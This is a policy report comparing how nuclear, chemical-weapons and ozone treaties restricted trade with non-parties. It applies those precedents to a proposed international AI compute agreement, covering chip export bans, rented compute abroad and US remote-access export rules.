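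At the treaty's 1990 review conference, a committee recommended that suppliers demand full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's current and future nuclear activities. The suppliers met in Warsaw in 1992 and made these safeguards a condition for significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states.

Under paragraph 4(a) of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should transfer items on the group's trigger list only if the buyer has a safeguards agreement in force for all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A state with two reactors would therefore have to open both to safeguards before it could import anything on the list. It would not have to join the treaty, although opening its whole programme would remove much of the reason to stay out.

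The treaty's parties, importers as well as exporters, endorsed the policy at their 1995 conference and added a further demand. Principle 12 of the conference's Decision 2, which the Zangger Committee reprints, calls for recipients to accept full-scope safeguards and make a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons before any new supply arrangement.

Still, the full-scope rule has less legal force than Article III.2. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws. The group does not make collective decisions on export licences, so members have no formal way to stop another member's sale. Changing the guidelines requires unanimous consent, so a member can also block any amendment that would rule out its own exports.

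The guidelines also contain two exceptions. Paragraph 4(b) allows exports that are essential to the safe operation of existing facilities, if those facilities are under safeguards. Paragraph 4(c) exempts agreements and contracts made before 3 April 1992, or before the supplier adopted the policy if it did so later. China later used this exemption to justify reactor sales to Pakistan.

### The exemption for India

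In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. India had nuclear weapons and uninspected facilities, so the 1992 rule blocked this cooperation. The suppliers debated an American proposal in Vienna and adopted a special policy for India by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) allows suppliers to sell India trigger-list items and related technology for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. Suppliers must tell each other which transfers they have approved. Extra restrictions still apply to sensitive exports, such as enrichment technology.

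The suppliers based the policy on steps India had taken or promised to take. India would separate its civil facilities from its military ones in phases and declare the civil ones to the IAEA. It would also sign an Additional Protocol (an agreement giving inspectors wider access) for those facilities, control its own nuclear exports and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

The waiver does not specify what would happen if India held another nuclear test, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out. But any supplier can ask for consultations under the group's ordinary guidelines. The current guidelines list a nuclear explosion as a reason to consult and ending supplies as a possible response.

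The exemption in effect returned India to something close to the original Article III.2 condition. Inspectors would have access to the facilities that received imports and to others that India declared civilian, but not to its military reactors. In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) welcomed the decision because it would let India resume full civil nuclear cooperation with other countries.

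The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to exempt India a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". It rejected the American argument that the exemption would bring India into the non-proliferation mainstream. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom argued that the exemption violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and objected to American pressure on six governments that had opposed the deal.

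Article III.2 gives little support to the claim that the waiver violates the treaty, because the waiver allows supplies only to safeguarded facilities. Critics have a stronger argument under Article I, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make nuclear weapons, because imported fuel could leave more Indian uranium for bombs, as in the example of the two reactors. But critics would have to persuade other states that selling fuel for inspected reactors counts as such help. The waiver conflicts much more clearly with principle 12, since India had accepted neither full-scope safeguards nor a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. However, principle 12 is a conference decision, not an article of the treaty.

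### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China began helping Pakistan build reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, under a 1991 contract. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the other members that it had already committed to a second reactor there. The Washington Times (2010) reported that they treated the reactor as "grandfathered", or exempt because China had committed to it before joining.

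China then agreed to build two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that this expansion was part of a 2003 agreement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). If so, the commitment to build them also predated China's membership. The Arms Control Association disputed this in a report quoted by NDTV, arguing that other states had widely understood the exemption to cover only the first two reactors. The US State Department also disagreed with China's account, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

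Paragraph 4(c) leaves room for this dispute because it exempts "agreements or contracts" without requiring them to name particular reactors. IDSA, an Indian research institute, says China and Pakistan still base their nuclear cooperation on an agreement of indefinite duration, and reports that a Chinese official confirmed involvement in as many as six power projects. If a general agreement like this counts, the exemption could cover new reactors for as long as both governments want to build them.

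The critics' reading fits the guidelines better. Under paragraph 4(d), suppliers with exempt contracts "undertake to strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full-scope policy. An exemption meant to let suppliers finish existing contracts is a poor basis for starting new projects years later.

China also told the group in 2011 that it had informed the IAEA of the planned exports in 2004. Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that outsiders could not check this because those communications are confidential. Dawn reported that Western governments pressed China for more information at the group's meeting that June, but diplomats said China showed no sign of reconsidering.

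World Politics Review's *Understanding U.S. Policy on China-Pakistan Nuclear Deal* reports that the IAEA had meanwhile approved safeguards for both new reactors. The sale therefore met the treaty's requirement for safeguards on the exported item. But Pakistan kept other facilities closed to inspectors, so the sale failed the suppliers' requirement for safeguards across the whole state, unless the exemption for older contracts applied.

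The Indian exemption plausibly influenced the timing of China's new reactor sale to Pakistan. The Express Tribune's *‘Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG’* (2010) cites an expert's view that the exemption had probably emboldened China, and Pakistan was by then demanding the same trading rights as India. But the exemption cannot explain the cooperation as a whole, because China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s.

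### Purchases outside the official channels

The 1992 rule governs sales that a government knows about and licenses. But a state can also build a weapons programme from ordinary industrial goods or through intermediaries who hide the real buyer. Pakistan obtained much of its enrichment technology this way from European companies, through a network run by the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

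Treaty membership did not prevent such purchases either. The suppliers' history describes a treaty member, evidently Iraq, that bought dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. The group's guidelines did not yet cover dual-use goods, and the suppliers responded in 1992 with separate guidelines for them. In 2004 they added "catch-all" controls, which let governments block exports of unlisted goods that might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

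The trigger list also begins with a general warning against defeating its purpose by transferring component parts. Without that warning, an exporter could send a controlled machine in pieces and argue that no single piece was on the list. But the warning helps only if someone recognises what the pieces are for.

### Did the restriction bring states into the treaty?

The dates do not fit the claim that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule brought South Africa, Argentina and Brazil into the treaty. Defenders of the rule can point to these states because all three had uninspected nuclear facilities in the 1980s, later joined the treaty and now belong to the group. But South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991. Argentina and Brazil agreed to full-scope safeguards in December 1991, four months before the rule took effect. Argentina then joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

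The United States had required full-scope safeguards for its own exports since 1978, so earlier national restrictions may have had some influence. Changes of government and better relations with neighbours probably mattered more. India, Pakistan and Israel, the non-parties with the most advanced weapons programmes, have never joined the treaty. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, six years after the suppliers adopted the rule.

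India accepted more inspections and made several other commitments to regain access to foreign fuel and reactors, which suggests that the restriction was hurting its civil nuclear programme. But the suppliers lifted the restriction without getting India to join the treaty, and so gave up much of their leverage over India. It is harder to tell how far the restriction slowed any weapons programme, because military facilities could use domestic materials and secret purchases.

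In the history published by the IAEA, the suppliers defend full-scope safeguards as a uniform standard that supports peaceful trade. They report that they have refused exports to few treaty parties and that almost all refusals involved states with unsafeguarded programmes. This suggests the rule mostly affected the states it was meant for, but the account is the suppliers' own and includes no figures.

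The same document acknowledges a complaint from non-members that suppliers impose rules on countries that had no part in writing them. The Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, notes that states with nuclear weapons, inside or outside the treaty, open only selected facilities to inspectors. The rule therefore requires more inspection of Pakistan than the treaty requires of China, its supplier. The suppliers can reply that the treaty itself makes this distinction, but a state that never accepted the treaty has little reason to be persuaded.

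India still wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* reported that China blocked India's application in 2016, partly because India is outside the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the group has rejected every bid from India and Pakistan because they are outside the treaty. So treaty membership still has some value to a would-be supplier, even though India can import without it.

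The treaty parties' joint statements on exports have weakened since 1995. At the 2010 review conference, the parties encouraged each other only to "consider whether a recipient State has brought into force IAEA safeguards obligations". A draft from the 2022 conference referred to the stronger 1995 principle and repeated the 2010 wording, but the conference ended without agreement.

The suppliers made only technical changes in 2025. The Nuclear Suppliers Group updated its dual-use list in July. In November, the Zangger Committee limited its controls on heavy water, which some reactors use, to exports meant for reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told the treaty's latest review conference that it had reaffirmed its guidelines in 2025. The group's history, revised in May 2026, still includes both the full-scope condition and the special policy for India.

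### A condition on the item or on the state

The table shows how each rule would affect the non-party with one imported and one home-built reactor. The last row shows the total ban that Scher and colleagues' description of Article III.2 implies.

| Rule | Imported reactor | Home-built reactor | Must the buyer join the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article III.2 | Inspected | May stay closed | No |
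| Suppliers' rule of 1992 | Inspected | Inspected | No |
| Terms of the 2008 exemption | Inspected | Inspected only if the buyer declares it civilian | No |
| Total ban on exports to non-parties | Not supplied | May stay closed | Yes |

If a supplier requires inspections only of the item it sells, inspectors get some access, but the buyer can develop weapons at other sites. Requiring inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities closes that gap if the buyer accepts. If the buyer refuses, the supplier loses the sale and inspectors gain no access, as under a total ban. A state that can build its own reactor may well refuse. The stricter condition also gives suppliers a reason to seek exceptions, especially when the buyer is a large market or an ally.

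In a compute agreement, a condition modelled on Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow a party to sell chips to a state outside the agreement once that state had opened those chips to inspection. The state could keep chips from other sources closed to inspection. A full-scope condition would require the state to open every covered cluster in the country before it could buy any chips from a party. Chemical and ozone treaties have their own versions of this choice.

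## How did the chemical weapons and ozone treaties restrict trade with non-parties?

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, each with its own export rule. A party may never send nerve gas to a non-party, but it may sell a non-party a listed chemical used in cosmetics if the buyer's government signs a certificate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted both imports from non-parties and exports to them. People who want trade restrictions in other treaties often cite it as a case where such restrictions led states to join.

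### Three schedules of chemicals

The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the convention's lists, called schedules. Inspectors could not watch the whole chemical industry, so the negotiators used the schedules to pick out the chemicals that most needed declarations, inspections and trade controls. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on the treaty's trade rules, explains that each chemical's schedule depends on its risk and on how much of it industry uses. Rautenbach and Kumar, who wrote the chapter, both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention.

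| Schedule | Examples | Ordinary uses | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Few or none | Banned since 29 April 1997, when the convention entered into force |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Textile dyeing | Banned since 29 April 2000; before that, allowed with a certificate |
| 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Plastics; cosmetics and cement | Allowed with a certificate |

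Even parties can trade Schedule 1 chemicals with each other only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. A party's total for these purposes may not exceed one tonne. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state.

The Schedule 2 ban also prohibits parties from buying these chemicals from non-parties, so a non-party loses customers as well as suppliers. The ban exempts weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods.

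The schedules take into account a chemical's industrial uses as well as how deadly it is. Phosgene was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics makers use it in very large quantities. Banning its sale to non-parties would have hurt many ordinary factories. By the same reasoning, AI chips would belong in Schedule 3, since most buyers want them for uses that a compute agreement would allow.

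### What an end-use certificate contains

The certificate for Schedule 3 exports comes from the government of the importing state. Under Part VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, it must contain:

- a statement that the chemicals will be used only for purposes the convention allows
- a statement that they will not be transferred again
- the types and quantities of the chemicals
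- their end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users.

American law puts this duty on the exporter. A regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, bars anyone from shipping a Schedule 3 chemical from the United States to a non-party without a certificate from the importing government. The exporter may also need an export licence.

A certificate is much weaker than the nuclear condition in Article III.2, because OPCW inspectors have no right to enter a non-party and check how the buyer uses the chemical. The exporting state must also take any other measures needed to keep the goods in permitted use, but it must decide for itself what they are. If it doubts the buyer, its main option is to refuse the sale.

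If N had bought its 195 chips under a certificate of this kind, it could have truthfully named P's developer as the end user and AI training as the end use. Whether the promise of permitted use covered the run would depend on how the agreement defined permitted use. The certificate would be more helpful if it also had to state the total size of any run the chips would join.

### The plan for tighter Schedule 3 rules

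The negotiators left open whether exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties needed other measures. Under the annex, the parties' conference was to consider the question on 29 April 2002, five years after the convention entered into force.

The conference took up the matter early, in May 2001, but first relaxed the rule. OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) records that it dropped the certificate requirement for products containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical and for packaged consumer goods. Any party could still apply stricter rules. The conference also asked the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, to consider further measures and report back at the next annual session.

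The OPCW's Executive Council did not approve a decision on exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties until 8 November 2006, according to its *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2007). A review conference reaffirmed the decision in 2008. But the parties never agreed to extend the Schedule 2 ban to Schedule 3, and Rautenbach and Kumar still list these exports as legal with a certificate.

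The export volumes suggest why a ban had little support. The OPCW reported that twelve parties declared exports of 4,418 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals to seven non-parties for 2005. Triethanolamine, which is used in cosmetics and cement, made up 48% of that total.

The same declarations show that parties broke the stricter rule by transferring 114 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals to two non-parties more than five years after the ban took effect. The governments involved told the OPCW what they had done to correct this. The true figure could be higher, since the OPCW can count only what parties declare.

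Incomplete national laws were a large part of the problem. The 2008 review conference found that 101 parties, more than half the membership, had not yet fully enacted comprehensive legislation to implement the convention. If a party has no export law, banned goods can leave the country without its government knowing. According to the OPCW, the conference also found differences of "considerable magnitude" between the exports that some parties declared and the imports that others declared. Rautenbach and Kumar list some mundane but plausible causes, such as untrained customs officers, confusion over units of weight, and goods that left in December and arrived in January.

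### Did the chemical bans bring states in?

OPCW officials think the trade restrictions helped prevent proliferation and promote universal membership. The 2001 decision refers to the "effective contribution" of such measures to both goals, and Rautenbach and Kumar make the same claim in very similar words. Neither source gives figures, and the Schedule 2 ban was only a year old when the conference adopted that wording.

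The best evidence that the trade bans encouraged states to join comes from places with large chemical industries. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 partly because the bans would have reduced their sales if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before it entered into force. The United States also had another reason to join, since it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

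Taiwan, which has a large chemical industry, also sought membership for years because of the Schedule 2 ban, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. This problem would be more serious for a compute agreement, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If only recognised states could join, a ban on all trade with non-parties would cut the parties off from their main supplier.

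Membership grew from 87 states in 1997 to 181 at the end of 2006 and 193 by 2023. Most of this growth came after April 1997 and much of it after April 2000, which is consistent with an effect of the bans but also with steady diplomacy. Six states joined in 2006: the Central African Republic, Comoros, Djibouti, Haiti, Liberia and Montenegro. None was a major chemical producer, and the OPCW credited their accession partly to visits, technical help and regional meetings.

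Governments that had chemical weapons, or that faced enemies with them, seem to have cared more about security than about trade. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, soon after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes. Syria stayed out for thirteen years after the Schedule 2 ban began. It joined in 2013, within weeks of a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes.

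Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. By 2007 its chemical and pharmaceutical companies had adapted to the bans on trade in Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals without serious losses. A ban on Schedule 3 chemicals would have hurt them more, but there was no consensus for one. Israeli leaders also worried about Syria's chemical weapons and about inspectors asking to enter the nuclear site at Dimona. Egypt has tied its own membership to the removal of all weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, including Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the convention in 2023.

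The chemical weapons record suggests that trade bans can persuade a state to join if its companies need the trade and its government has no strong reason to stay out. The parties kept the bans narrow to protect commerce, so a state like Israel lost little by staying out.

### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics cleaning, destroy it, as do halons, which were common in fire extinguishers. The Montreal Protocol made its parties cut their production and consumption of these substances. A country outside the treaty could have kept making them, attracted factories from countries that had joined, and sold the products back to those countries. This problem resembles that of P and N, and the negotiators addressed it with Article 4, which restricts trade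 with non-parties.

As agreed in 1987, the article gave parties one year from the protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989 to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties, so the deadline was the start of 1990. The initial export ban was narrower. The original text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, barred only certain developing countries, which had extra time to make their own cuts, from exporting to non-parties, starting in 1993.

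The other parties faced an accounting rule, printed in East Germany's official law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). The protocol calculated each party's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

with each substance weighted by how much damage it does to ozone. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. Suppose a party made 100 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of one, imported 10 tonnes and exported 30, of which 20 went to non-parties. Before 1993 its consumption would have been 80 tonnes. From 1993 the same trade would have given 100 tonnes, because it could subtract only the 10 tonnes it had sent to other parties.

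This is a useful precedent for a run-based count. The ozone treaty did not bind the non-party or limit its consumption, but a party could not lower its own count by sending chemicals there. A compute agreement could similarly require P to count the FLOP that its developer performed in N. The evidence would be harder to get, because CFCs were made in the exporter's own factories, where officials could measure them, whereas the computation in N never passes through P.

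An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced the partial export rule with a full ban. Under the version now published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, every party had to stop exporting the original CFCs and halons to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Later amendments added more substances, each with its own import and export bans. Both bans began in 2004 for hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which many companies had adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs.

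The article also required parties to list goods containing the original substances and then ban imports of those goods from non-parties. The list, adopted in 1991, included refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, most aerosols and portable fire extinguishers. European law gave customs officers the product codes for these goods, so they could stop a shipment without testing it.

Goods made with the substances but not containing them were much harder to control. A factory might clean a circuit board with a CFC that then evaporates, leaving a board that looks like any other. An importing country would have needed reliable information about what had happened inside each foreign factory. The negotiators gave the parties until the start of 1994 to determine whether they could ban or restrict such imports. In November 1993 the parties concluded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* that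 this was "not feasible" at that stage, and asked their technical panel to review the question regularly.

The rules on technology are weaker. Parties promise "to the fullest practicable extent" to discourage the export to non-parties of technology for making or using the substances. They must also not provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the substances. Neither rule applies to technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the substances.

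Parties to the Montreal Protocol may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and trade rules, and it has submitted data showing this. The 1987 text allowed only imports from such a state, and the amended text allows exports too. According to an official summary by the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties had until 31 March 1993 to report full compliance and claim this exemption. A similar clause in a compute agreement might let the parties keep buying chips from Taiwan, though its drafters would need a word other than "State" because many governments do not recognize Taiwan as one.

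The amended article also treats a state as a non-party for a particular substance if the state has joined the protocol but not accepted the controls on that substance. A compute agreement would need a similar rule if some parties accepted a lower cap and others kept the old one. Otherwise a developer could place its node in a state that had joined the agreement but never accepted the lower cap.

### Trade rules or money?

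By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, the first UN treaty to achieve this. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a policy brief for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, draws on the protocol's approach to trade with non-parties. It suggests that negotiators consider banning imports of plastics and their raw materials from non-parties to prevent free-riding.

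The trade bans were a serious threat because the protocol could not enter into force until its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. A non-party therefore risked losing access to most of the market from the start. Each new member shrank the market still open to non-parties, which gave them more reason to join.

The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits another one.

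| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Ban on importing CFCs and halons from non-parties takes effect |
| March 1990 | Brazil joins |
| June 1990 | Parties agree on a fund to help developing countries pay for the change |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Ban on exporting CFCs and halons to non-parties takes effect |
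| May 1993 | Deadline for banning imports of listed products from non-parties |

All four countries joined before the export ban began, as one would expect if they wanted to avoid it. But China and India had made financial help a condition of joining, and joined only after the other parties agreed to provide it. Developing countries also had longer to make their cuts. The accession dates alone don't show whether countries joined because of the threat of losing trade or the offer of money.

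South Korea is a better test of whether the trade rules mattered. It exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, so it had a lot to lose from the product ban, and it did not rely on the fund. It joined just over a year before the ban, which is fairly good evidence that the trade rules influenced its decision. For many smaller countries that joined later, money and technical advice were probably more important. Replacements for CFCs were also becoming available, which made joining cheaper for everyone.

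Trade restrictions alone therefore probably did not produce universal membership. They worked alongside payments, longer deadlines and new products, and they protected members from non-member competitors. A compute agreement that adopted only the restrictions would copy just part of the ozone treaty's method.

In the mid-1990s, when rich countries were ending their CFC production, smugglers brought large amounts into the United States and Europe. This is a weaker objection to the bans on trade with non-parties than it first appears, because much of the smuggled supply came from Russia, China and India. All three were parties by then, so the bans did not apply to them. In 1997 the parties agreed on a system of import and export licences for ozone-depleting substances, which the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes as mandatory.

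Membership did not guarantee compliance either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because instruments in other countries could measure the gas in the atmosphere, whereas computation leaves no such trace.

### What a trade ban reaches

The chemical and ozone trade bans apply when goods cross a border. By themselves, they do not stop a party's companies from using goods already in a non-party state. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses such use through separate duties, including each party's duty to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad.

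The definition of an export determines how many of the four variants a transfer ban would cover. In 2008 the parties to the chemical weapons convention defined it, for their declarations, as the "physical movement" of listed chemicals from one state to another, so it doesn't matter who owns them. If a compute agreement used this definition, P's agency could not ship its own chips to N and argue that it had transferred nothing because it still owned them. The definition would also cover chips that a company with its seat in P sent to N, and chips that a subsidiary there received from P.

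The rental variant would still fall outside the ban, because P's developer moves no chips. In the other variants, the ban would cover only the shipment, not the training run. If P's agency had put its node in N before P joined, it could use the node for repeated training runs without exporting anything.

A rule on goods made with a controlled substance comes closest to covering a model trained abroad. Like the circuit board, the finished model is made using something restricted but does not contain it. P could ban imports of any model above the cap that a developer had trained partly in a non-party. The ban would apply in all four variants because it would not depend on who owned the chips in N or when they had arrived.

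The ozone parties gave up on this kind of rule because they could not tell how foreign factories had made each product. A model's parameters also carry no reliable record of how many FLOP went into them or where. But P would have a big advantage over a customs officer inspecting circuit boards, because the importer is the developer that designed the run. It has the records and is subject to P's courts.

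If a developer left a model on servers in N and used it from P, a rule limited to imports would still not cover it. Miotti's draft would, because it also bans use.

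## Would barring chip transfers to non-parties stop such runs?

A few companies make all the advanced AI chips, so governments could control chip sales more easily than sales of industrial chemicals or refrigerants. A ban on sending chips to non-parties would make it much harder to build a new node in N. It would have little effect on chips already there, and it would not stop P's developer from renting them.

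### What Article VI would do

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids parties from selling or transferring AI chips, or the equipment to make them, unless the Coalition Technical Body authorises and tracks the transfer. It sets a presumption of approval for chips going to another party and a presumption of denial for chips or equipment going to a non-party. Equipment going to another party needs the consensus of the Executive Council, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a factory could supply a state for much longer.

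The Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared cluster. Where tracking isn't feasible, production would have to stop. A batch of 195 new H100s therefore could not lawfully be delivered to N unless the Technical Body made an exception.

This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten say that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. They think a plant for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. In their view, tracking new chips remains workable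 even when compute thresholds are so low that searching for hidden facilities no longer is.

Under the article, no "Party" may sell or transfer chips, but the sellers are companies such as Nvidia. Scher and colleagues clearly meant to include commercial sales, since governments sell few AI chips. The transfer rule should expressly cover entities within a party's jurisdiction, as the draft's ban on large training runs already does.

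They also see access to chips as a reason to join, since a party may make and own AI chips under monitoring without fear that other states will act against it. But N also has an incentive to stay out. If no new chips can reach non-parties, the chips already there become scarcer, and N's cloud firms could charge P's developer more for them.

### The ban applied to the node in N

In the agency variant, Article V of the draft leaves P little room to argue that moving its own chips to its own data centre is not a transfer. The article requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and approval by the Technical Body. It also lets inspectors observe the transfer and mentions routing and custody, so "transfer" evidently includes moving chips without selling them. A company with its seat in P would face the same check. A subsidiary in N could not buy chips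 from a supplier in a party state, because the presumption of denial extends to entities outside the parties.

All three could still use chips that reached N before the agreement took effect. P's developer would see the negotiations coming and could ship its chips in time, as the Soviet army moved tanks before the treaty on conventional forces. 195 H100s would cost about $6 million, based on the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16.

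If the developer rents chips already in N, no chips move. The developer sends code, data and model updates to N, and Article VI covers none of these.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that a non-party's developers could rent chips inside a party, and they accept this because the Technical Body would be monitoring those chips. If necessary, they write, parties could also ban such rentals or cut off non-parties' access to AI models. Neither the article nor its notes discuss the reverse case, in which a party's developer rents chips inside a non-party, where the agreement provides no monitoring. The draft's ban on large runs would still apply to that developer, but the transfer rule would not stop it from renting the chips.

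Other proposals have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found export controls on AI chips in three of them. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues covers non-parties' use of cloud computing. The comparison has no entry for parties' developers buying compute from non-parties.

N could also obtain chips from another non-party or from smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. The node in N needs only 195, about 1/500 of the lower estimate. Controls that allowed smuggling on that scale might still keep a non-party from building a huge data centre, but they would not prevent it from building a node this small.

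Barring transfers should have more effect over time, because old chips fail or become uneconomic. Suppose N has 1,000 H100s when the agreement begins, gets no more, and retires 200 a year. After four years it would have 200 left, which is still enough for the node. Meanwhile, better training methods would let the same chips produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft restricts research in order to stop these improvements, but researchers in non-parties would be free to continue.

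### How many chips are outside the likely parties?

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If cloud firms in non-parties held just 1% of those 3.36 million chips, and the chips performed like H100s, the firms would have enough for about 170 nodes of the size in the example.

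These counts are by owner, so they do not show how many chips are in each country. An American company's chips may be in Malaysia or Brazil. Epoch has identified facilities that house only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, although it was looking for large sites. Estimates of the stock also differ widely. The RAND study of European compute put Europe and the United States together at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026.

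According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The paper also states that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation.

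The amount of compute outside an agreement depends mostly on whether the United States joins. If it does, about a quarter of the large clusters in that 2025 count could be outside, and fewer if China also joins. If it doesn't, almost three-quarters would be outside even if every other country joined, and the parties could hardly keep chips from non-parties.

For a low cap, though, figures on large clusters can be misleading. A country with no major AI data centre may still have a university or cloud firm with 195 suitable chips. The distribution of large clusters is also changing. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places to build, mainly because large projects are finished soonest there. Other Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers.

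### What American export rules do about rented chips

The best evidence on how such a restriction works comes from American export controls on AI chips, which began in 2022 and mainly target China. The controls are national rules and do not cap training, but they soon faced the problem of companies using chips in other countries.

The first gap was foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS, the American export-control agency, confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the rule still applied. A similar test in a compute agreement would treat P's subsidiary in N as part of P.

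Renting chips was harder to prevent. The United States has not treated the supply of cloud computing power as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Companies that could not buy chips could therefore rent them. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese company iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the limits on shipments.

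Congress has considered two remedies. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which then needed Senate approval and the president's signature. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. In June, two congressmen introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

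The export-control agency then attached the restriction to the chips instead of the cloud service. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

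The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre abroad later starts supplying such a customer, the centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had these customers must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. This deadline suggests that the agency did not think such arrangements were rare.

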